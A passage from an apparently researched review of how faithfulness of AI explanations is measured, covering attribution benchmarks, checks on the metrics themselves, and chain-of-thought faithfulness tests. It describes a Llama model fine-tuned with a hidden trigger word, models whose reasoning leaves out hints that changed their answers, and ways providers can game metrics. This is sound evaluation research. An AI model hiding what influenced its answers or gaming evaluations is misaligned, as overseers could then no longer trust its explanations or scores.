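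| Attribution | x | c | Error in the unit test | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' answer | 15 | 0 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Shapley values | 10.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 9 | 40.5 | 0 |

The "correct" attribution has the worst infidelity, even though every detail of the model is known. Knowing how a model works does not determine how to divide a joint effect among its features. Lee and colleagues chose to add c first and x second, while Shapley values average over both orders. Shapley sampling's error of 0.073 in the interaction test therefore doesn't show that the method misdescribed the network.

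The cancellation test uses the opposite order, adding the cancelling feature second. If a feature would contribute 4 but another feature cancels it, the output is 0 and the correct attributions are 4 and −4. The XAI-Units documentation likewise gives the cancelling feature the negative of the contribution it cancels. Lee and colleagues explain that the gradient-based explainers, including DeepLIFT, can give both features zero here because the cancellation switches off a hidden unit, so no gradient passes through it. Adding the cancelling feature first would also give both features zero, but those zeros hide the conflict that the test is meant to reveal. A doctor, for example, would want to know that a drug had masked a fever. *CAFE* (2023) reports the same failure for several explainers on another small network.

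The meaningful-zero test has a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues want an explainer to give importance to a heart rate of 0, but their formula measures the change when the feature is set to 0, so the correct attribution for a feature that is already 0 is 0. The near-perfect scores in that column therefore do not show that explainers can detect meaningful zeros. Using a baseline of 70 beats per minute instead of 0 would test this properly.

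In another test, some features add the same constant to every class's logit. This doesn't change the class probabilities, so these features should get no importance. In Captum, a widely used software library, DeepLIFT gave them an average squared attribution of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place. When they computed attributions for the logits and applied the step as DeepLIFT's designers recommend, the error fell to 0. Without a known answer, a user might have blamed the model or the method instead of the code.

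### Built image classifiers and a trained trigger

*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) describes hand-built image classifiers, both convolutional and vision-transformer, whose correct attributions are known exactly. The explainers tested on them highlighted every instance of an object even when only some contributed to the output, as Grad-CAM did with the two animals in the blocked network. They also misdescribed non-linear relationships and failed to show when a picture belonged to a class because something was absent.

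*Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023), which also used a purpose-built classifier, found that Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad were good at identifying pixels that raised the output but wrongly marked many pixels as lowering it.

Nobody can set the weights of a language model by hand, so Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made a milder and a stronger version, and both responded to the trigger every time in testing. A correct explanation should put all the importance on that word and so score 1.

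| Explainer | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The explainers rank in the same order for both versions, but the scores for the milder one are all close to zero. Fine-tuning determined what the model does when it sees the trigger, but not how it does it or how the other words affect the response. The stronger version is closer to a built model, but it lost much of its general ability, with 8% accuracy on school mathematics problems compared with about 50% for the others.

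### Replacing the weights with random ones

Sometimes only part of the answer is known. The sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. The correct heatmap is unknown for both networks, but an explanation of what the network learned should change when its weights are replaced. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) similarly uses models trained so that a feature should matter more to one than to another, although exactly how much it matters to each is unknown.

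Passing the randomised-weights check is weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, because it would produce a different map for each network.

Failing the randomization check is stronger evidence against an explainer, but there are exceptions. For example, suppose a picture is black, with value 0, except for one bright pixel. Input × Gradient gives every black pixel an importance of 0 whatever the weights are, so it highlights the same pixel for both the trained and the random network. Both maps are correct for a black baseline, because only the bright pixel differs from it. An evaluator who finds similar maps should therefore repeat the check on inputs whose features all differ from the baseline.

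### From a small built model to a large trained one

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data and scored the explainers on those. In the cancellation test, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the built network to 0.060 on the trained ones, while the error of the LIME variant with few features rose from 0.092 to 0.113, reversing their ranking. In the interaction test, Integrated Gradients went from a perfect score to an error of 0.084, slightly worse than the 0.074 for Shapley sampling.

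The researchers suspect that the trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients were blocked. But these networks learned the rule imperfectly (their mean squared prediction error was 0.160), so attributions that are correct for the built network may be slightly wrong for them. Either way, a ranking from a built network did not hold for networks trained on the same task with only three hidden layers of 100 units.

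A good score on a built model shows that the software works and that the explainer can describe one behaviour in isolation. The explainer may still fail on a large network, which combines many behaviours and often has correlated features. A bad score is more informative, provided the correct attribution does not depend on an arbitrary order. It disproves any claim that the explainer handles that behaviour in every model, and users can learn from it what to check. For example, Integrated Gradients can miss a cancellation, so two zero attributions do not prove that neither feature matters.

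*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) recommends simulations with realistic data from the field where the explainer will be used. For a credit model, an evaluator could generate applications with realistically correlated features, label them by a known rule, and train the same kind of model that the lender uses. Before scoring explanations, the evaluator should change features one at a time and in pairs to check that the model has learned the rule. The results would be more informative about the lender's model than results from a ten-feature network, but Haufe and colleagues caution that no set of synthetic tests can cover every real situation.

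## Checking whether the metric itself works

Faithfulness metrics can be wrong, just like the explanations they score, so researchers also test the metrics themselves (metric validation). In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrow two terms from psychological testing. A metric is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Checks on a metric range from the easiest, which needs only a random explainer, to the hardest, which needs an explanation known to be perfect.

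### Beating a random explanation

A metric should at least score a real explanation above random numbers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call a metric's success rate at this its diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P( metric scores u above v | u is more faithful than v )

Here u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues took u from one of six explainers and made v by giving every word a random importance. They drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, the language model BERT and a small convolutional network. Random guessing would score 50%.

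| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of importance with the probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
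| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric can only be 0 or 1. Removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The metric succeeded in 8.1% of cases, and most of the other 91.9% were ties rather than cases where it scored the random explanation higher.

Comprehensiveness failed on about a quarter of the pairs, but some of these failures may not be errors, because an explainer can do worse than random on a particular text. Chan and colleagues prove that if the assumed order is wrong with probability at most ε, the estimate is off by at most ε. If ε is 10%, the true figure for BERT could be between about 67% and 87%. Comprehensiveness may also have had an advantage, since one of the six explainers was occlusion, which makes nearly the same calculation.

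The results also depend on the data and on the version of the metric. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of only 39% for normalised comprehensiveness and 35% for normalised sufficiency. Versions that account for the size of each attribution reached 53% and 46%. Diagnosticity varied more between datasets than between explainers, so evaluators should measure it on their own data.

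Scoring explanations above random numbers is an easy test for a metric that has to rank several good explainers. A harder test, used to validate F-Fidelity, mixes increasing amounts of noise into an explainer's maps. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations in words by editing the models.

### Consistent rankings across inputs and settings

Most other checks compare rankings. Suppose a metric ranks five explainers in the order ABCDE on one image and BACED on another. Five explainers form ten pairs, and the two orders disagree on two of them, A–B and D–E. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs on which the orders agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total:

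tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6

Identical orders have a tau of 1, and reversed orders have a tau of −1. Spearman's rank correlation for the same two orders is 0.8, so values of the two measures are not interchangeable. With only five explainers, a tau of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement, because 14 of the 120 possible orders agree with ABCDE at least that well. A random order would therefore do so about 12% of the time.

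For rankings from many images, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently a metric ranks explainers across images. It is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues applied several metrics to four explainers and an edge detector, using a network that classified 86% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC when the 100 most important pixels were replaced with the average colour. This value was partly due to the edge detector, which does not use the network and which AOPC consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37, and replacing the pixels with random colours reduced it to 0.13.

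Alpha can be low even for a perfect metric. If one explainer is more faithful for pictures of frogs and another for ships, the metric should rank them differently on different images. But when alpha is low, an evaluator can't use the average ranking to choose an explainer for the next image. The replacement colour, by contrast, should have little effect on the ranking, since both colours stand for a missing pixel. Yet the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first with random colours.

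Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, propose the same kind of check for a different family of metrics. They join four photographs into a mosaic, two from the class being explained and two from other classes, and assume that evidence for the class lies mainly in the two photographs from that class. If an explainer assigns 6 units of positive importance to those two photographs and 2 to the others, its precision is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. For explainers that also report negative importance, they define counterparts of other classification measures, such as sensitivity and specificity.

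They then calculate alpha across mosaics. They also check whether the mosaics that score low with one explainer score low with the others. A metric that passes this check could be used to identify images that are hard to explain. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, the average correlation between explainers' scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.67, depending on the metric. But a low correlation does not prove that the metric is bad, because explainers with different weaknesses may do badly on different images.

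### Small changes and large ones

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, check whether a metric responds to changes of different sizes. Their software, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the image or to the network's weights. Slight noise leaves the predicted class unchanged and should hardly affect the metric's scores, while heavy noise changes the class and should lower them. The table shows the ImageNet results for faithfulness correlation and pixel flipping. Each figure is the average of the results for image noise and weight noise, and the best possible is 1.

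| Test | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay similar after slight noise | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Scores change after heavy noise | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Explainers keep their ranks after slight noise | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Scores are lower after heavy noise | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The third row is the strongest evidence against faithfulness correlation. The ImageNet test compared three explainers, so random rankings would leave an explainer's rank unchanged a third of the time, almost exactly the reported 0.34.

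The 0.5s in the first row are less worrying. That test averages p-values from a statistical comparison of the scores before and after the noise. If the noise only moves scores up and down at random, the p-values average about 0.5, so even a good metric may have an overall average closer to 0.88 than to 1.

The tests with heavy noise rest on a questionable assumption, because an explanation of a network with scrambled weights can be faithful to that network, and a valid metric should then give it a high score. Hedström and colleagues also warn that reliability does not establish validity. In their own results, a metric called Complexity preserved the ranking perfectly under slight noise, although it measures only how widely an explanation spreads its importance, not whether the explanation is true.

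### Agreement between metrics of the same claim

Metrics that test different claims should sometimes disagree, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, so only disagreement between metrics that test the same claim is evidence against them. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a film review containing the phrase "amazingly well", LIME ranked last of four explainers on sufficiency but first on the share of words that must be removed to change the predicted class. These results are compatible because sufficiency keeps the important words, while the other metric removes them.

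Tomsett and colleagues compared two versions of AOPC that test the same claim but use different replacement colours. The rank correlation between the two versions across images was 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the explainer. The correlation between AOPC and a metric that removes one pixel at a time was much lower, between 0.00 and 0.34.

The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They applied 17 explainers to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, and scored the results with 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. This produced 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores. For each explainer, they tested whether its ranks from the faithfulness metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would.

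On images, the metrics agreed significantly in 44% of cases on average, compared with the roughly 10% expected by chance. They agreed about Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients, in every combination of network and dataset, but never agreed better than chance about occlusion. Changing the network or dataset made little difference to overall disagreement. Because the 11 metrics test different claims, the 44% figure does not show how well metrics that test the same claim agree.

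Klein and colleagues warn that a study with one or two metrics can favour an explainer by accident, and they recommend averaging its ranks across many metrics. But five of the 11 metrics (pixel flipping, region perturbation, deletion, IROF and ROAD) are variations on removing features in order of importance. An average rank therefore counts that approach five times, and no one chose that weighting for a reason. Sarpong and Commey recommend using diverse metrics and reporting where the metrics disagree, which an average would hide.

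In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) compared metrics on photographs and film reviews. Their results for one image network, ResNet-50, show that two closely related metrics can give opposite rankings. One is AOPC, and the other is AOPC minus the average fall in the network's output when the least important pixels are removed first.

| Explainer | AOPC, most important first | Difference between the two orders |
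|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 |

Removing pixels at random already lowers the network's score by 0.599 on average, so AOPC barely separates Grad-CAM from random numbers. The subtraction cancels most of this shared drop. It also moves Grad-CAM from third place to first, because removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranks as unimportant lowers the score relatively little. Across all the models and explainers in the study, the correlation between the two metrics was only 0.29.

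M4 also includes a metric that compares an explanation with the average of the explanations for several models. Its correlation with infidelity was −0.59, which means the two metrics tended to agree, because lower infidelity is better. However, if a model uses an unusual shortcut, a faithful explanation should differ from the average, so it would score poorly on this metric.

### Full marks for a perfect explanation

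Metrics that agree may still all share a fault, so the last check requires an explanation known to be correct. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) uses decision trees to get such explanations. A decision tree tests one pixel at a time, and each result determines which pixel it tests next, until it reaches an output. Following this path shows which pixels the tree used for a given image.

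The researchers trained two decision trees to predict a number calculated from the counts of circles, squares and crosses in a picture. One tree was trained on shapes against black backgrounds and the other on shapes against photographed textures. Each explanation consisted of the pixels on the path through the tree, weighted by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each test. The table gives average scores on 2,000 pictures of each kind.

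| Metric | Perfect score, according to the researchers | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate (one region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use. They attribute the lower scores on textures to unfamiliar inputs, since a black patch blends into a black background but not into a texture.

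Their conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the explanations were perfect only in identifying which pixels the trees used. In an invented example, a tree first tests pixel p. If p is dark, the tree outputs 1. If p is bright, it tests pixel q and outputs 1 if q is bright and 0 if q is dark.

| p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 1 |
| Dark | Bright | 1 |
| Bright | Dark | 0 |
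| Dark | Dark | 1 |

When both pixels are bright, the tree tests both, so the explanation should include both. If the four cases are equally common in training, the test on q reduces the variance of the outputs twice as much as the test on p, which gives weights of 2/3 for q and 1/3 for p. Darkening q alone lowers the output by 1, and darkening p alone lowers it by 0. The infidelity is therefore ((2/3 − 1)² + (1/3 − 0)²)/2 = 0.11. It is above zero because the weights measure variance reduction rather than how far the output would fall, so it doesn't indicate an error in the metric.

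Region perturbation has a different problem. Its highest possible score here is 0.33, so expecting a score of 1 was a mistake. Darkening q and then p produces falls of 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.33, and the opposite order averages 0.

The infidelity of 86 million also suggests that the weights are the problem. The researchers' formula keeps the number the trees had to predict between −0.92 and 0.92, so changing a picture can move a tree's output by at most 1.84. An average squared error in the millions can only come from multiplying pixel changes by weights in the wrong units.

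The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is more interesting, because changing the units would not affect a correlation. Unfamiliar inputs may explain the fall, but the two trees also used different pixels, and their impurity weights may have predicted the effects of removing pixels less well on textures.

A fairer version of the check uses a model whose correct attributions are undisputed. For a weighted sum such as 3a + 2b + c, these attributions should give an infidelity of 0 and a faithfulness correlation of 1, provided that the attribution and the metric use the same baseline. Any other result means there is an error in the software or its settings. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest using linear regression as a source of faithful explanations for testing metrics.

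### From decision trees to neural networks

Even a flawless result on decision trees would be weak evidence about how a metric performs on neural networks. A tree's output stays the same until a pixel crosses a threshold and then jumps, while a network's output usually changes gradually. Trees also use isolated pixels from all over a picture, whereas convolutional networks detect local patterns, and metrics that remove whole regions were designed for such patterns. Tomsett and colleagues tried to use very simple models to obtain explanations known to be correct, but found that the results did not indicate how metrics behaved with more complex models.

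A metric's failure on trees counts against using it on any kind of model, but researchers can't use a correlation of 0.79 on trees to correct scores for a network. Results may transfer better between networks. Hedström and colleagues found that four metrics had similar strengths and weaknesses on a convolutional network and two vision transformers. But those metrics compare heatmaps with marked objects, so the finding may not apply to faithfulness metrics.

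Recent studies have improved individual metrics without settling which are valid. Their checks usually cover one part of the problem, such as detecting added noise or recognising an explanation that fits an edited model. Meanwhile, researchers are applying metrics to new kinds of data before there is evidence that they work there. Pereira and colleagues use two faithfulness metrics on 32 tabular datasets. They describe several metrics in the Quantus library as already validated on images, citing a tutorial that uses climate data. But when Hedström and colleagues ran tests with Quantus, they found that faithfulness metrics ranked explainers inconsistently on images, and they did not test tabular data. A developer with a new type of data still has to repeat the checks.

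### Explainers made to fit the metric

Choosing explanations to maximise a metric is harmless if the metric measures exactly what the user wants to know. For example, the lender looking for the two most helpful improvements should pick the pair that lowers the score the most.

Trouble starts when the metric also counts something else. Suppose a developer trains an explainer to find the patch of a photograph whose removal lowers the model score the most, and the fall has two causes (the numbers are invented):

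| Patch | Fall from lost evidence | Fall because the grey patch looks strange | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's ear | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| The edge of the fence | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The explainer will learn to highlight the fence. Its score will improve during training, but its explanations will become less useful for finding out what the network recognised. Testing with a replacement not used in training, such as an average of neighbouring pixels, could expose this if it made the fence look less strange.

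An explainer can get a high score without using the model. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best performers. It gives low importance to flat areas of colour, which lose little information when replaced with the average colour. Tomsett and colleagues recommend that metric designers look for ways to trick their own metrics.

Rescaling the attributions can also raise a score. Suppose a metric deletes each word with a probability equal to its attribution and rewards a large fall. If an explainer assigns 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to four words, the metric deletes 1.2 words on average. If another assigns 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the metric deletes 3.3 on average, which will probably cause a larger fall even though the top word is the same. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*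 (2026) proposes correcting for how much information each explainer's scores are expected to remove.

A provider can get a good score without training anything. One option is to generate explanations with occlusion and score them with infidelity measured one feature at a time, which guarantees a perfect score if both use the same baseline. The provider can also calculate many metrics and publish the best result. If 11 metrics ranked 17 explainers independently and at random, any given explainer would have a 49% chance of coming first on at least one metric and an 88% chance of reaching the top three on at least one. Real metrics overlap, which lowers these chances, but the provider can get more attempts by varying the baseline and the number of removed features.

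An auditor can make this harder by choosing the metric and its settings before seeing any scores and by asking the provider for every metric and explainer it tried. The auditor should then score the chosen explainer on new inputs, with a replacement that played no part in its training or selection, and compare it with a random explainer and, for images, an edge detector. If the edge detector does as well as the provider's explainer, the score isn't evidence that the explanations describe the model.

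## Scoring explanations that a language model writes

A language model can explain its answers in sentences, which contain no feature scores to add up or rank. If a model labels the newsgroup post "Atheism" and writes, "The author argues that there is no evidence for God", an evaluator can delete that argument from the post and see whether the label changes, as when measuring the comprehensiveness of a rationale. But many explanations cite general knowledge or intermediate conclusions, which can't be deleted because they aren't in the input.

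It also matters whether the model explains itself before or after answering. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the text describes how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the text. An explanation written after the answer may be accurate, but it can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought may have, though the model might have given the same answer without it.

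### Inserting a hint

Most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful are based on a test that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. The evaluator asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats the question with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the explanation should mention the hint. The score is the percentage of switched answers whose explanations mention it.

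In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models a hint as a Stanford professor's opinion, as metadata, or as black squares marking an option. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did not mention it.

A test like this needs a control. In an invented example, an evaluator asks 200 questions. With the hint, 60 answers change to the hinted option, and the explanations for 15 of them mention the hint. With an irrelevant hint, such as a remark about the professor's office hours, 12 answers change to the same options.

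The usual score is 15/60, or 25%. But the control suggests that about 12 of the 60 answers would have changed anyway, because the model's answers vary or any extra sentence disturbs them. That leaves about 48 changes caused by what the hint said. At most 15 of those 48 explanations mention it, so at least 33 leave out something that changed the answer. The mention rate for the 48 is between 3/48 (6%) and 15/48 (31%), since up to 12 of the 15 mentions could belong to answers that would have changed anyway.

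The evaluator may conclude that this model often leaves this kind of hint out of its explanation when the hint changes the answer. The result does not show that the rest of the explanation is false, or that the model omits other influences. The figure of 12 is only an estimate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence about a model whose outputs vary, so the evaluator should ask each question several times.

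Researchers must also decide what counts as mentioning the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models had switched to the hinted answer. The table gives the share of explanations that each classifier counted as mentioning the hint.

| Classifier | All cases | Sycophancy hints (someone's opinion) | DeepSeek-R1, all hints |
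|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| Set phrases, then a vote by three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

A model can mention the professor's opinion in its chain of thought and then argue for the answer as if the opinion had not influenced it. The phrase search accepts such a chain, but a judge that looks for reasons may reject it. The choice of classifier also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the second classifier and seventh with the third.

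Other studies report lower figures for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that it acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The studies used different prompts and judges, so the gap between 39% and 59% is less informative than the gap between 59% and 7%, which Chua and Evans measured using the same method.

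Judges also make mistakes. The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used as a judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the explanations it accepted mentioned the hint, and it accepted only 31% of all the explanations that mentioned it. If a judge with these error rates accepted 15 explanations in the invented test, it would be right about roughly 5 of them and would miss about 12 that mentioned the hint. Its total of 15 would be close to the true total of about 17, even though most of the explanations it accepted did not mention the hint.

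Hint tests also stop working when models ignore the hints. If hints changed only 3 of 200 answers, the score would depend on three explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests fail in this way as models improve, and cite Anthropic's 2025 statement that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies instead of using hints, such as different lines of reasoning that support the same answer to two contradictory questions. Mayne and colleagues expect these inconsistencies to become rarer too.

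### Comparing effect with mention

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed a test based on small edits to the input. In the simplest version, the evaluator inserts a random adjective or adverb. If the model's answer changes and the new explanation doesn't contain the inserted word, the explanation fails.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that omits a word that changed the model's answer. The model read that a man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to decide whether it followed that the man was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the text described the building as "greyish", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

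A model can pass every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since the inserted word will always be there. The 2024 paper by Siegel and colleagues therefore correlates two quantities across many edits:

score = corr( ½ Σ |p after − p before|, mention )

The first is half the total change in the class probabilities, which is 0.94 for "greyish". The second is 1 if the explanation contains the word and 0 if not. A model that always repeats its input in its explanation gets no credit, because the second value is always 1.

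For Llama 2 70B, this correction reversed which of two tasks had the better-scoring explanations. When an inserted word changed the model's answer, the explanation omitted that word 24% of the time on commonsense questions and 29% of the time on pairs of sentences, a slightly better result for the commonsense questions. But the correlation was only 0.08 for commonsense questions, compared with 0.41 for sentence pairs. The commonsense explanations mentioned most inserted words whether or not they affected the answer.

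The hint test can use the same idea. Suppose that 7 of the 140 explanations for answers that did not move also mention the hint. The mention rates are then 25% where the answer moved and 5% where it did not, and the correlation between moving and mentioning is

(15 × 133 − 45 × 7) / √(60 × 140 × 22 × 178) = 0.29

If both rates were 25%, the correlation would be 0, and a mention would say nothing about whether the hint had an effect.

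The correlation also depends on how often the edits change the answer. If the mention rates stayed the same but only 1% of edits changed the answer, it would fall to 0.09. Rates this low do occur in practice. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. In a 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues proposed a score called F-AUROC that uses only the two mention rates. For one set of explanations it equals (1 + 0.25 − 0.05)/2 = 0.60, where 0.5 means that mentions are uninformative and 1 is perfect. They asked each model for explanations of several lengths and combined the results, so that a model is not penalised for being brief or thorough. Within each model family, larger models scored higher.

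Another version of the score counts every unchanged answer as a success. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) warns that this version can approach its maximum when edits rarely change the answer. For the invented hint test, this version gives 1 − 45/200 ≈ 78%, although only 25% of the relevant explanations mention the hint.

All these scores depend on finding the inserted word in the explanation, so they can miss a synonym or accept an illogical explanation that contains the word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning an edit if and only if it changed the decision. Siegel and colleagues had warned that a model trained on such a score might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, so any improvement needs to be confirmed with a different kind of test.

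### Interfering with the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 whether the answer depends on the chain of thought at all. They altered the chain in four ways:

- **Early answering:** cut the chain short and ask for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** put an error into one step and let the model continue.
- **Filler tokens:** replace the chain with dots.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the beginning and let the model continue.

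A changed answer counts as evidence that the chain is faithful in the first three tests, and as evidence against this in the fourth. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, instead score the chain by how much the original answer's probability falls. If replacing the chain with dots lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3.

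Neither outcome is conclusive. If the answer stays the same, the model may have worked out the missing steps internally, so the chain could still describe what the model does. If the answer changes, the cut-off text may have confused the model, much as grey patches confuse an image classifier. A chain can also determine the answer while omitting an important cause. For example, a professor's hint might lead the model to write a one-sided argument that never mentions the professor, and the model might then base its answer on that argument.

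Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, deal with the first problem by changing the model's weights. They split the chain into sentences and train a copy of the model to make one sentence less probable. They then ask the copy to answer without writing out any reasoning. They count the chain as faithful if unlearning any one sentence changes the answer. A second score ranks the sentences by how much unlearning each one lowers the probability of the original answer.

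The method needs evidence that the training removed the right information and little else. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, the probability of the target sentence fell by 43% on average, while 98% of answers to other questions in the dataset stayed the same. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 63.9% to 63.8%.

Tutek and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound because an answer may survive if the unlearning failed or if the model had a second valid way to reach it. However, accidental changes can raise the score, especially for long chains. If unlearning each of ten sentences had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer, 26% of chains would pass by accident. Unlearning irrelevant sentences as a control would show how large this effect is. The test also can't detect an influence that the chain leaves out, because it unlearns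 only what the chain contains.

Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, from 2023, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two sets of numbers are. It does this without changing the chain of thought or the model's weights. Suppose that "Posting" and "Host" contribute 0.35 and 0.15 to the label "Atheism", and 0.30 and 0.20 to the explanation. The cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, is 0.98. CC-SHAP does not check what the explanation means, so the score would be 0.98 even if those two header words had led the model to write that the author argues against God.

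### Informative though incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava use three kinds of evidence to argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't report everything that influenced a large network, and leaving out one influence does not make the rest false.

First, they ran other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, up to 60% of these chains passed the filler test, and at least half of those that could be tested by unlearning passed that test. This shows that the written reasoning was often connected to the answer, but not that it disclosed what the reader needed to know.

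Second, Zaman and Srivastava generated many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 chains, that chance was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for two others. For the metadata and black squares, extra chains made little difference. They take this contrast between hints as a sign that the chains mentioning the professor weren't lucky exceptions. But different base rates could produce the same contrast. If each chain independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 chains would mention it 81% of the time, compared with 8% if each had a 0.5% chance. A user normally sees one chain, so the single-chain rate is more relevant.

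In the third and most convincing experiment, the researchers took chains that a hint had influenced but that didn't mention it, and attached them to the original question without the hint. Chains written under the professor's hint raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models, so they carried part of the hint's effect. For the larger Qwen3-32B, however, chains written under the metadata hint lowered that probability.

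The reply is right that a hint test measures whether an explanation reports one known influence. An evaluator should therefore write that 45 of 60 explanations omitted the hint, rather than that 75% were unfaithful. But for someone monitoring a model for improper influences, the omission may be the failure that matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that treats monitorability as separate from faithfulness, because a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors.

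### Predicting the model's other answers

An incomplete explanation may still help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues turned this into a test. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other language models then predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

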